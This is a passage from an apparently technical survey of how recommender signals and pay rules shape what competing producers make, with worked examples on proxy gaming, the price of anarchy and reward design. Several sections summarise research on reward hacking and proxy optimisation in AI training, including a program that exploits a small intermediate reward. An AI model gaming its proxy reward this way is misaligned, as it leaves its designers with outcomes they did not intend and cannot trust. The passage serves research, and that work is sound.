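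The producer's choice of effort also depends on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose instead that each unit of effort $k$ has a constant cost $c_k$ and that the producer has a budget of 1. Each unit of budget spent on effort $k$ raises the signal by $m_k/c_k$ points, so the producer spends the whole budget on the effort with the highest ratio. The table compares the two kinds of cost, with $r = 1$ in the first.

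| Weight on clicks from exaggeration | Change in enjoyment, rising costs | Change in enjoyment, linear costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | +0.05 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | +0.15 | +0.25 |

With linear costs, cutting the weight to 0.4 doesn't change what the producer does, because titles still add 0.4 points per unit of budget and quality adds only 0.25. The producer moves budget to quality only when the weight falls below 0.25, and then moves all of it.

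The test also assumes that the two efforts have separate costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that multitask research has studied cases where they don't. If the efforts are substitutes, with an extra cost of $0.5\,e_1 e_2$ for doing both, full weight on titles gives 0.13 units of quality effort and an enjoyment change of −0.33. Reducing the weight to 0.4 raises quality effort to 0.21 units and the enjoyment change to +0.07. The reward for quality effort is the same in both cases, but the producer does more of it because they put less effort into titles.

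The formula also assumes that each unit of effort has the same effect on the signal, and on enjoyment, as the one before, that the producer knows these effects, and that they would make neither kind of effort without the reward. The test captures only distortion, whereas *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by both its distortion and its risk.

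### What competition changes in the test

So far, the producer has earned a fixed rate per point of signal. On a real platform, the exposure that a given score brings depends on rivals' scores. The mix of efforts can nevertheless stay the same. Suppose exposure depends only on producers' scores, and a producer decides to reach a score of $S$. The cheapest way to get there still has efforts in proportion to $m_k/c_k$, so enjoyment changes by

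$$S \times \frac{\sum_k v_k m_k/c_k}{\sum_k m_k^2/c_k}$$

With full weight on exaggerated titles, each additional point of score changes enjoyment by $-0.25/1.25 = -0.2$ points, so stronger competition that pushes scores up would make each video worse. With the weight at 0.4, each additional point of score adds about 0.12 points of enjoyment, and the same competition would improve the videos.

The formula doesn't determine how high the scores go or which producers users end up seeing. Finding those requires solving the full game between producers. The formula also fails if producers can choose which audience to serve, because the same video then has a different score for each user. If producers have different costs, the test must be applied to each one separately, and the signal may improve some producers' work and worsen others'.

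*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) studies how much effort producers make. In its model, several producers each choose a quality level $q$ at a cost of $q^\beta$, and the platform shows the item in each rank with a fixed probability. The platform ranks by quality itself, so producers cannot game the ranking. The model therefore applies to a platform that has already solved the problem of which kinds of effort to reward.

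### Why a good track record does not settle the matter

Past data can show a strong positive correlation between a signal and enjoyment even when the test is negative, so a platform that checks its signal this way can be misled. Suppose four videos differ in clicks and enjoyment, both measured in points, because their makers differ in talent and habits. The platform then starts to reward clicks, and every producer responds as in the first example, adding 0.25 units of quality and 1 unit of exaggeration.

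| Video | Clicks before | Enjoyment before | Clicks after | Enjoyment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| D | 5 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 3.25 |

The correlation is 0.86 both before and after the change, even though every video has become less enjoyable. The correlation measures how videos differ from one another at one time, so it doesn't detect harm from a change that all four producers make equally. Video D has the most clicks and the highest enjoyment in both periods, so the fixed-catalogue loss from picking the top video is again zero.

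*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on AI training, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy correlates with the true reward under an existing pattern of behaviour, but the behaviour that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the existing pattern did. With the old catalogue as the starting point, clicks would be hackable, since the producers' best response lowers enjoyment. To apply the cost-weighted test, a platform needs to know what producers could do and how easily, and old content may contain little evidence of either.

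### Signals that leave something out

A signal can also do harm when every effort it rewards is good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an optimiser a proxy that includes only some of them. The designer's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The attributes draw on shared resources, represented by the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, and each has a minimum value.

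Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest value. Otherwise, the optimiser could take a little more from an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. They point out that this need not be a bad outcome, since the lowest value may be tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome is as bad as one cares to name:

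- For any level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than $u$.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on $u$.

Under these conditions, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below $u$. The set of states with utility at least $u$ is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the optimiser can still raise the score by giving up some of the omitted attribute to gain some of an included one. The proxy's maximum therefore lies outside the set, where utility is below $u$. Compactness is also necessary, because without it one can construct an incomplete proxy and a path that optimises it while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

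When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close to zero, and each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows.

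Their illustration is a recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. For example, suppose the system starts with 1 point each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 points each of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

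| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the included attributes are scarce and their sensitivity is high. Utility peaks when all four attributes are equal and then declines. Gaining the last 0.1 points of proxy score lowers utility by about 1.9 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy. In this version, the loss is limited because attributes cannot fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires an omitted attribute that can fall much further. Their utility measure also includes the platform's revenue, so it is broader than user welfare.

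They propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when the designer can't list what the proxy leaves out. The other is to update the proxy as conditions change, always including the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5 points, then stopping.

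Updating is guaranteed to help only if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly between updates. If it can waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies achieves the best possible state. At each step, the designer includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds the rest fixed.

The theorem covers a single optimiser that controls every attribute, but part of the argument also applies to each competing producer. If a higher score always brings more exposure, a producer who spends time on something the signal omits, such as checking facts, can gain exposure by moving that time to something the signal rewards. This argument is weaker when the top video gets all the exposure, because a producer who is far ahead gains nothing from a higher score. Diversity and community well-being depend on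 the whole catalogue, so no single producer controls them and the theorem doesn't directly apply.

The remedies are also harder to apply when producers are independent. A platform can't simply hold fixed the work that the signal doesn't reward, and updating the signal helps only if the platform does so faster than producers adapt.

### Which efforts a scoring rule can induce

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out which efforts a scoring rule could bring about. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. An evaluator sees only certain features, such as test scores, which rise with the effort behind them, and announces a rule that turns these features into an overall score.

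In the paper's main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units toward each grade. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 units toward the test grade and nothing toward homework, while an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 units toward homework and nothing toward the test. Cheating and copying each raise one grade faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both grades takes two-thirds of an hour of each, or 80 minutes in total. If grades rise linearly with these units, studying is the best use of the student's time only when the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the total.

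If an hour of studying added only 1 unit to each, 20 minutes of each kind of dishonesty would achieve the same result and leave 20 minutes to spare, so no rule that rewards higher grades could get the student to study.

The general test is to find the least effort that could replace one unit of an action without lowering any feature. If this is less than one unit, no scoring rule that rises with the features can induce the action. Otherwise some rule can, and Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a weighted sum is enough (Theorem 3). The same holds for a mix of actions, so the weighted-sum form of most ranking scores isn't itself an obstacle. The agent's budget and how quickly returns diminish affect which weights are right, but not whether suitable weights exist.

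For the video producer with linear costs, spending 0.25 units of budget on titles brings as many clicks as spending a whole unit on quality, so no rule that rises with clicks alone can get the producer to spend on quality. A second signal could help. Suppose the platform also records whether viewers finish a video, and producers can game that record with cliffhangers at 1 point per unit of budget. Some weighting of the two signals induces quality if a unit of budget spent on quality adds more than 0.75 points to the second signal, because matching its effect on both signals would then take 0.25 units spent on titles and more than 0.75 on cliffhangers, which is more than one unit in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about review sites, where a restaurant can buy either good reviews or visits but can raise both by serving better food.

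The result assumes that the evaluator knows how effort affects the features. It also assumes that each extra unit of an action is equally hard for the agent, which is why the agent can abandon an action completely. If each extra unit is harder than the last, as in the first version of the cost-weighted test, the agent still puts some effort into quality even when the signal is poor. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to more general cost functions and to agents who don't fully understand the rule, though its agents need only pass a threshold.

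The result carries over to many producers if each has a fixed amount of effort to allocate and a higher score always brings more exposure. Each producer then chooses the actions that maximise their own score, whatever their rivals do. But the same weights must work for every producer, and a rule that leads a skilled producer to put effort into quality may still leave a less skilled one better off gaming the score. Competition may also change the total amount of effort, which the result treats as fixed.

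### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The strictest standard for a proxy is that it stays safe however hard anyone optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this standard for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying to collect reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if no available policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another, and hackable otherwise. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) connects this research to the multitask model.

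Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

Such safe simplifications disappear once the program can vary its behaviour freely. If the available policies include an open set, meaning roughly that behaviour can shift slightly in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value (Theorem 1). Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because they also include an open set.

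The video site shows why. Suppose the platform gives exaggeration zero weight, so the signal counts only quality effort, and producers can make just three videos: a plain one, one with a unit of quality and one with a unit of exaggeration. The signal ranks the quality video first and ties the other two, so it never places a less enjoyable video above a more enjoyable one. But if producers can mix the two efforts freely, the signal ranks a video with 1.1 units of quality and 1 unit of exaggeration above one with 1 unit of quality alone, even though users enjoy the first less (0.6 versus 1). To rule out every such reversal, the signal must penalise exaggeration at exactly half the rate at which it rewards quality.

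By contrast, a weight of zero passes the cost-weighted test, and even a weight of 0.4 does. The test covers only the mix that producers would choose, whereas hackability covers every possible mix, including ones nobody has a reason to make. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never cause harm in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition in *Correlated Proxies* as less strict, because it applies only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with and compares the outcome with existing behaviour.

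A proxy that is nearly right may still do serious damage. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a step on the way to the goal. The program stays at that step indefinitely, because going on to the goal would mean a long wait before it could collect more reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward (Theorem 2). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, the points must not all lie on a single line, which excludes only unusual cases. A platform might try to apply this result by restricting what producers can make, for example by requiring standard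 titles, but it would still have to find such a proxy for the choices that remain.

These theorems concern a single agent who maximises the proxy. Producers instead each maximise their own exposure, so even a signal that ranked every possible catalogue in the same order as user welfare would not guarantee a good equilibrium. Two producers might both make videos for the largest audience and leave a smaller one with nothing it enjoys, even if the platform measured enjoyment perfectly.

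## Separating the cost of a bad signal from the cost of competition

Users can lose out even when the score measures their enjoyment perfectly. Suppose a video site knows exactly how much each viewer will enjoy each video, ranks videos by that figure, and pays producers one unit for every point of enjoyment they provide. Of its 100 viewers, 70 like football and 30 like chess. Each viewer gets 1 point of enjoyment from a video on their subject and none from any other. Two producers make one video each.

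If both producers cover football, they share the football fans and earn 35 each. Either would earn only 30 by switching to chess, so neither switches. Welfare is 70 points, although one video of each kind would give 100. No other pair of choices is stable, because a producer alone on chess could earn 5 more by moving to football.

The price of anarchy is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, which here is 100/70, or 1.43. The signal has no part in this loss. It is identical to enjoyment here, so the adapted loss from the first section is zero. The missing 30 points belong to a separate term. Let $C^*$ be the best catalogue for users that the producers could make. The total shortfall is then

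$$W(E, C^*) - W(S, C_S) = \big[\,W(E, C^*) - W(E, C_E)\,\big] + L_{\text{adapted}}$$

The term in brackets is what users lose to competition when the score is right. In the example, this loss is zero if the audiences are 60 and 40, because a producer then gains more by serving all the chess fans than by serving half of the football fans. It is also zero if a third producer enters, because a third of the football fans is a smaller audience than all the chess fans.

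### When producers never settle

Competition may also have no stable outcome. In another invented example, three viewers rate three possible videos differently:

| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Viewer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Viewer 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Two producers make one video each for three viewers. The site shows each viewer the video they like better, and producers are paid according to exposure. If one producer makes A, the other can win two of the three viewers with C. B then beats C by two viewers to one, and A beats B by the same margin. If both make the same video, they split the viewers evenly, and each can gain by switching. The producers therefore keep changing their videos forever.

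In 2018, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proposed a recommender that prevents this by using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It credits each participant with what they add, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. Suppose the available videos are A and C, and a set of videos is worth the enjoyment from its best one. For viewer 3, C adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it follows A, averaging 0.75. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it follows C, averaging 0.25. If the site uses these averages as the probabilities of showing each video to each viewer, the two producers each get a total exposure of 1.25 across the three viewers, and neither can gain by switching.

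Stability lowers total enjoyment in this example. The shares for each viewer add up to the enjoyment from the best available video, so viewer 2 sees nothing half the time. Total enjoyment is about 2.1 points. Under the ordinary ranking, any two different videos give 2.5, so the endless switching did not reduce viewers' enjoyment. In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) report that Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz themselves showed that welfare under the Shapley rule could be arbitrarily bad. Yao, Li and colleagues don't consider a stable outcome essential, and they study average welfare while producers keep changing what they make.

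### How exploration changes what producers make

In the exposure game of Hron and colleagues, producers choose from a continuous range of content. A vector $s_i$ of length 1 describes producer $i$'s video, a vector $c$ describes a viewer's taste, and their inner product $\langle c, s_i\rangle$ is the predicted match. The recommender shows the viewer video $i$ with probability

$$p_i(c) = \frac{\exp(\langle c, s_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\langle c, s_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

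and each producer maximises the average of this probability over all viewers. The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of exploration, meaning how often the recommender shows something other than the best match. Near zero, the best match always wins. At very high temperatures, every video has the same chance.

Hron and colleagues find that exploration can hurt niche producers, even though it might be expected to give them exposure they would otherwise lack. When the temperature is high enough, there is an approximate equilibrium in which every producer makes the same content, aimed at the average taste (Theorem 3). A niche producer depends on the recommender to find the right audience, and a recommender that explores a lot does this badly.

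Suppose the football and chess site has 60 football fans, 40 chess fans and three producers, who earn money from exposure. A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0.

| Temperature | Exposure per producer if all make football | Exposure from switching to chess | Equilibrium | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 39.1 | Two football, one chess | 98 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 32.4 | Three football | 60 |

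With two football videos and one chess video, the higher temperature makes recommendations more random, which alone would lower viewer welfare from 98 to 74. The chess producer then moves to football, which lowers it further, to 60. A test on a fixed catalogue would detect only the first loss.

Hron and colleagues looked for the same effect with recommenders trained on film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM. They searched numerically for approximate equilibria among the producers. At a temperature of 1, the producers converged on nearly identical content in both datasets, whether there were 10 or 100 of them.

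Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, with producers who earn money from engagement. Higher temperatures made content more uniform and lowered user utility. The case for very low temperatures is weaker if stability matters, because their search found an equilibrium less often. On MovieLens, it found one in all 360 runs at temperatures of 0.1 and above, in 342 at 0.01, and in 269 when every viewer always saw the best match.

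These models fix how much each producer makes. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes each producer's subject and lets producers choose how much to make. More exploration by the recommender then lowers user satisfaction somewhat but raises output. When the recommender is precise, producers barely have to compete for their audiences, so extra videos bring them little extra traffic.

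Suppose two producers each have one devoted audience and a cost of 1 per unit of output. If the recommender chooses between them at random, viewers see their preferred producer half the time, and the model's formula gives an output of 0.5 units each. If the recommender is precise enough to show the preferred producer 95% of the time, output falls to 0.09 units each. Whether users are worse off depends on how much they value new content, and a measure of enjoyment per item doesn't capture that.

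### When producers specialise

Production costs also affect whether producers specialise. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt study this in a model that Hron and colleagues describe as close to their own, except that producers also choose quality. The length of the content vector represents quality, and the production cost is that length raised to some power $\beta$.

The power $\beta$ affects whether broad or specialised videos are cheaper per viewer. Suppose there are two equally large audiences with unrelated tastes and that length has its ordinary geometric meaning. A video worth $q$ to one audience costs $q^\beta$. A video worth $q$ to both has length $\sqrt{2}\,q$, so it costs $2^{\beta/2}q^\beta$ and reaches twice as many people. The broad video is therefore cheaper per viewer if $\beta$ is below 2 and more expensive if $\beta$ is above 2. This compares only costs, and the equilibrium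 also depends on what rivals make.

In the model of Acharya and colleagues, producers specialise for a different reason. A producer's reward is the probability that the recommender shows their content to a viewer, multiplied by how well the content matches the viewer's taste. A closer match raises both factors, so there are increasing returns to concentrating on one feature, which is one of the dimensions along which the recommender describes tastes. Acharya and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, every producer puts everything into a single feature. The proof requires varied tastes and viewers who care at least slightly about every feature. With the exponential rule above, it also requires enough competing producers.

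They find a simpler condition for the case where each viewer cares about only one feature and the recommender shows content in proportion to how well it matches. Let $m_f$ be the number of viewers who like feature $f$ and $n_f$ the number of producers who serve them. The allocation is an equilibrium exactly when

$$\frac{n_f}{m_f} \le \frac{n_{f'}+1}{m_{f'}} \quad \text{for every pair of features } f, f'$$

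With 70 football fans, 30 chess fans and ten producers, a split of seven to three satisfies this condition. With two producers, both serving football satisfies it too, because each gets 35 fans and would get only 30 by switching to chess. Producers roughly follow the sizes of their audiences, but an audience gets no producer when it is smaller than the one each producer already has elsewhere. Specialisation therefore protects a minority only if the minority is large enough to support its own producer.

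### How much competition can cost

More producers don't always reduce the loss, because there may also be more tastes to serve. Suppose $n$ producers face one audience of $n$ viewers and $n-1$ audiences of one viewer each. If every producer serves the large audience, each earns 1 and would still earn only 1 by switching to a small audience. Welfare is then $n$, whereas serving everybody would give $2n-1$. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the two, $2 - 1/n$, which is 1.5 for two producers and 1.9 for ten.

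Yao and colleagues prove that the ratio always stays below 2 in their model. The recommender shows each user the $K$ items with the highest predicted match, and the user picks one. The user's enjoyment is the predicted match, between 0 and 1, plus a random term that stands for everything the recommender can't foresee, such as the user's mood. Producers earn the enjoyment that they provide, which Yao and colleagues call engagement. If $\nu$ is the scale of the random term, which follows a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, then

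$$\text{price of anarchy} < 1 + \frac{1}{c}, \qquad c = \frac{(b+1)\ln(b+K)}{(b+K)\,\ln\frac{b+K}{K}}, \qquad b = e^{1/\nu} - 1$$

For a fixed amount of noise the excess over 1 shrinks at a rate of $1/\log K$, so the bound has the form $1 + O(1/\log K)$. The formula gives these upper limits:

| Items shown, $K$ | Little noise ($\nu = 0.1$) | More noise ($\nu = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
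| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.19 |

The proof uses two facts. Each extra producer adds less to welfare than the one before, and a producer's payoff is at least $c$ times what they add. Suppose an equilibrium has welfare $W$ and the best catalogue has welfare $W^*$. In equilibrium, no producer gains by switching alone to the content they would make in the best catalogue. The producers' combined payoff, which equals $W$, is therefore at least the sum of what each would get from switching alone. By the two facts, this sum is at least $c(W^* - W)$, so $W^*/W \le 1 + 1/c$.

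If producers don't know the whole game and learn by trial and error, a slightly weaker bound still holds for average welfare over time, provided that in the long run producers do at least as well as they would have with any single fixed choice.

In simulations with five producers and five items shown, the worst ratio among ten randomly drawn games was 1.42 with little noise and 1.02 with more. Yao and colleagues also simulated producers who chose among MovieLens films. With five producers, the best rate of random choice for users, among those tried, was 10%. At that rate, the loss was only around 10% of attainable welfare.

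Part of the improvement with larger $K$ comes from how the model counts enjoyment. A user choosing among several unsuitable items still gains from picking the one with the highest random term. With $\nu = 0.5$ and five items, that gain is 0.80 points even if nothing matches the user's taste, compared with 1.22 if one item matches perfectly. Every user receives this gain, so the ratio can improve even though a neglected minority may still have nothing made for it.

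Noise has the opposite effect in the exposure game, although both models use the same formula for the chance that a user gets each item. In Yao and colleagues' model, the random term is real enjoyment that the user can see and act on. In the exposure game, a higher temperature can just mean that the recommender shows people less suitable content. A platform therefore can't get the benefit found in Yao and colleagues' model by shuffling its rankings.

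### What producers are paid for

The limit of 2 no longer holds if producers earn money from exposure. With two producers, 60 football fans and 40 chess fans, paying for enjoyment leads to one football video and one chess video, and welfare is 100. If the site instead pays for exposure, and shows chess fans football when there is no chess video, both producers make football. Each gets 50 viewers, including 20 chess fans who don't enjoy the video, whereas a producer who switched to chess would get only 40. Welfare falls to 60 because only the football fans see something they enjoy.

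Paying producers for exposure can reduce welfare by any factor, as another construction by Yao and colleagues shows. One producer can make a video that gives the first of two users 1 point and the second nothing, or a bland one that gives each user a small amount $\delta$. Rival videos give neither user anything, and the site shows each user only the best match. A producer paid for exposure makes the bland video because it reaches both users. Welfare is then $2\delta$ instead of 1, which is smaller by a factor of $1/(2\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, users get a tenth of what they could have had. A producer paid for enjoyment would earn 1 from the better video and 0.1 from the bland one. Yao and colleagues note that platforms use both kinds of pay, and that pay for exposure is more common for new producers.

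"Engagement" in their theorem means the user's actual utility, so the bound is reassuring only if the recorded behaviour that determines producers' pay matches enjoyment. On the first section's video site it did not. Both producers exaggerated their titles, and viewers got 2 points of enjoyment instead of 7. The price of anarchy there is 1 when measured in clicks, because no outcome gets more clicks, but 3.5 (7/2) when measured in enjoyment, well above the bound that would hold if clicks matched enjoyment. Yao and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when pay and user utility are correlated but not equal.

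In the opening example, rewarding producers for enjoyment still left the chess fans with nothing, so a platform may want a different reward rule. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, call a rule individually monotone if a producer never loses by raising their own predicted match with a user while other producers' matches stay the same. Most people would want this property, since a rule without it would punish better content. However, *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* reports that another paper by Yao and colleagues found that non-monotone rewards can better align producers' incentives and raise user welfare.

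Suppose the site pays each producer only for what users would lose if that producer's video disappeared. Two football producers then earn nothing, because each duplicates the other, while one who switches to chess earns 30. The split between football and chess becomes stable, and welfare reaches 100. The rule is individually monotone, meaning that a better match never lowers a producer's own pay. But total pay falls if a rival raises a football video's match from 0 to 1, because the two producers then duplicate each other.

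This rule makes the best catalogue an equilibrium in general. When a producer changes their video, their pay changes by exactly as much as total welfare, so no producer can gain by moving away from the best catalogue. There may also be worse equilibria. The platform has to know what users would enjoy if a video were missing, and it may pay almost nothing to good producers who have close rivals.

Producers may not even reach the equilibrium that a reward rule creates. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) simulates five producers and five users, with one user's taste in the centre and the others around it. Welfare is highest when each producer serves a different user, which is also the equilibrium. But the producers know little about demand and make only small changes that bring an immediate gain. Two end up competing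 for the central user, two serve one outer user each, and the fifth serves neither of the remaining two users. The proposed remedy gives more weight to poorly served users, either in producers' pay or in the ranking. A three-week trial on a large short-video platform found statistically significant gains in engagement and content diversity, though higher engagement does not necessarily mean users enjoyed the content more.

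### When producers copy the platform's errors

A recommender estimates tastes from limited, noisy data and usually adds a penalty, known as regularisation, that pulls each estimate toward zero. A stronger penalty makes estimates less sensitive to noise (lower variance) but shifts them systematically away from the truth (higher bias). Wang and colleagues ask how strong the penalty should be once producers respond.

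The estimate minimises the squared prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the taste vector. Suppose there are nine popular items and one niche item, and the user's true taste is 0.8 for popular content and 0.6 for niche. Without noise, $\lambda = 1$ gives estimates of 0.72 for popular content and 0.30 for niche. The niche estimate shrinks more because there is less data on niche content.

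If the catalogue is fixed, this bias does not harm such a user. The recommender only has to rank the two types of content, and the popular type should come first. A strong penalty even helps, because it stops noise from reversing the order. Competing producers, however, tailor their content to the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that in equilibrium at least $K$ producers match it exactly, so any error in the estimate's balance between the two tastes becomes an error in the content. A perfect match would give the user 1 point, while content tailored to the estimate gives 0.97 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.88 at $\lambda = 10$.

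For users who prefer popular content, the best penalty is therefore weaker with competition than with a fixed catalogue, provided there are enough items and the noise is not trivial. For users who prefer niche content, the best penalty is small in both cases. In one simulation where users preferred popular content, any $\lambda$ of 10 or more was best for a fixed catalogue, while the best value with competition was between 0 and 1 for each of four reward rules. Simulations based on MovieLens and Amazon ratings also favoured a weaker penalty with competition. A platform that tuned its estimates on existing content would tend to choose too strong a penalty, and the harm would appear only after producers had adapted.

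### How to divide exposure between ranks

Exposure also works as a prize for quality. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (April 2026) studies how a platform should divide exposure between ranks when it observes quality perfectly and every producer's cost of producing quality $q$ is $q^\beta$. To maximise the quality of what users see, the platform should give all exposure to the top item, whatever the value of $\beta$.

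The answer changes if the platform cares about the average quality of everything producers make. Winner-takes-all is still best when $\beta$ is below 1, so that extra quality gets cheaper as quality rises. When $\beta$ is above 1 and extra quality gets more expensive, the best policy gives equal exposure to every rank except the last, which gets none. At exactly 1, all policies that give the last rank nothing do equally well. The paper's formulas give these values for three producers:

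| Cost power $\beta$ | Winner takes all: quality shown | Winner takes all: average quality | Equal except last: quality shown | Equal except last: average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When the marginal cost of effort rises, the same total reward can draw more effort from many producers who each do a little than from a few who each do a lot. The difference grows with the number of competitors. At $\beta = 2$ and 100 producers, average quality is about 0.02 under winner-takes-all and 0.10 under the equal split. A platform that cares about both kinds of quality should give the top rank at least as much as any other, the last rank nothing, and all ranks in between the same amount.

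All users in this model agree about quality, so it doesn't cover neglected minorities. But it shows that low average quality across a catalogue is weak evidence of a bad signal, because winner-takes-all exposure can produce low average quality even with a perfect score.

### Attributing an observed loss

An analyst can find out where a loss comes from by correcting one part of the system at a time and letting producers adapt after each change. Every welfare figure has to use the same definition of enjoyment.

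1. Measure welfare under the present score and pay.
2. Re-rank the present catalogue by surveyed enjoyment. The gain is the fixed-catalogue part of the signal's cost.
3. Work out what producers would make if the score were enjoyment and their pay rule stayed the same. The total gain from step 1 is the cost of the signal.
4. Change the pay rule so that producers earn the enjoyment they provide. The further gain is the cost of the old rule.
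5. Compare the result with the best catalogue that the producers could make. What remains is the cost of competition.

Suppose a site has 60 football fans, 26 cookery fans and 14 chess fans. Three producers make one video each and earn money from exposure. An exaggerated title attracts more clicks from a subject's fans but halves their enjoyment to 0.5 points. If no video suits a viewer, the site shows one at random.

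| Score | Pay | What producers make | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Exposure | Three football videos, exaggerated titles | 30 |
| Enjoyment | Exposure | Three football videos, accurate titles | 60 |
| Enjoyment | Enjoyment | Two football videos, one cookery video | 86 |
| Best catalogue | – | One video on each subject | 100 |

Re-ranking the current catalogue gains nothing, because all three videos are the same. Of the 70 missing points, the signal accounts for 30, the pay rule for 26 and competition for 14. Correcting the pay rule before the signal would give the same figures here, with welfare rising from 30 to 56 and then to 86. The order may matter on other sites. If it does, the analyst can report both versions or average them, which is another use of the Shapley value.

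How much of the welfare loss is attributed to the pay rule rather than to competition depends on the rule chosen for step 4. If each producer earned only what their video added to users' enjoyment, one of the two football producers would move to chess and welfare would reach 100. Someone who considers that rule practical could attribute the last 14 points of the loss to the pay rule too.

Steps 3 to 5 are difficult on a real platform. They need a model of producers' costs and options, like the one in the audit that Hron and colleagues propose, and that model may have several equilibria to choose from. Real producers may also be far from any of them, as the simulation with five users showed, so it is worth checking whether the model predicts the present catalogue before relying on it for other rules. Errors in estimated tastes count toward the signal's cost, but re-ranking alone won't reveal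 the effect of errors that producers have already built into their items.

Simpler checks can narrow down the cause. If good chess videos exist but chess fans seldom see them, the likely cause is the score or too much exploration. If nobody makes chess videos, the analyst can estimate what a producer would earn from one under the present pay rule and under a rule that paid for enjoyment. If the video would be worth making only under the second rule, the present rule is the cause. If it would not be worth making under either, the audience is too small to attract a producer away from larger ones.

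Under the assumptions of Yao and colleagues' bound, competition alone always leaves users with more than half of the best attainable welfare. The site in the table provides only 30%, so an analyst who accepted those assumptions could conclude, without working out any equilibrium, that the score or the pay rule also contributed to the loss.

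## Allowing for a recommender that learns while producers respond

So far we have assumed that the recommender has every item's score and that producers have reached an equilibrium based on those scores. A real recommender has to learn about items by showing them to people. Producers know this, and they know that what they publish today affects how often the recommender will show their work later.

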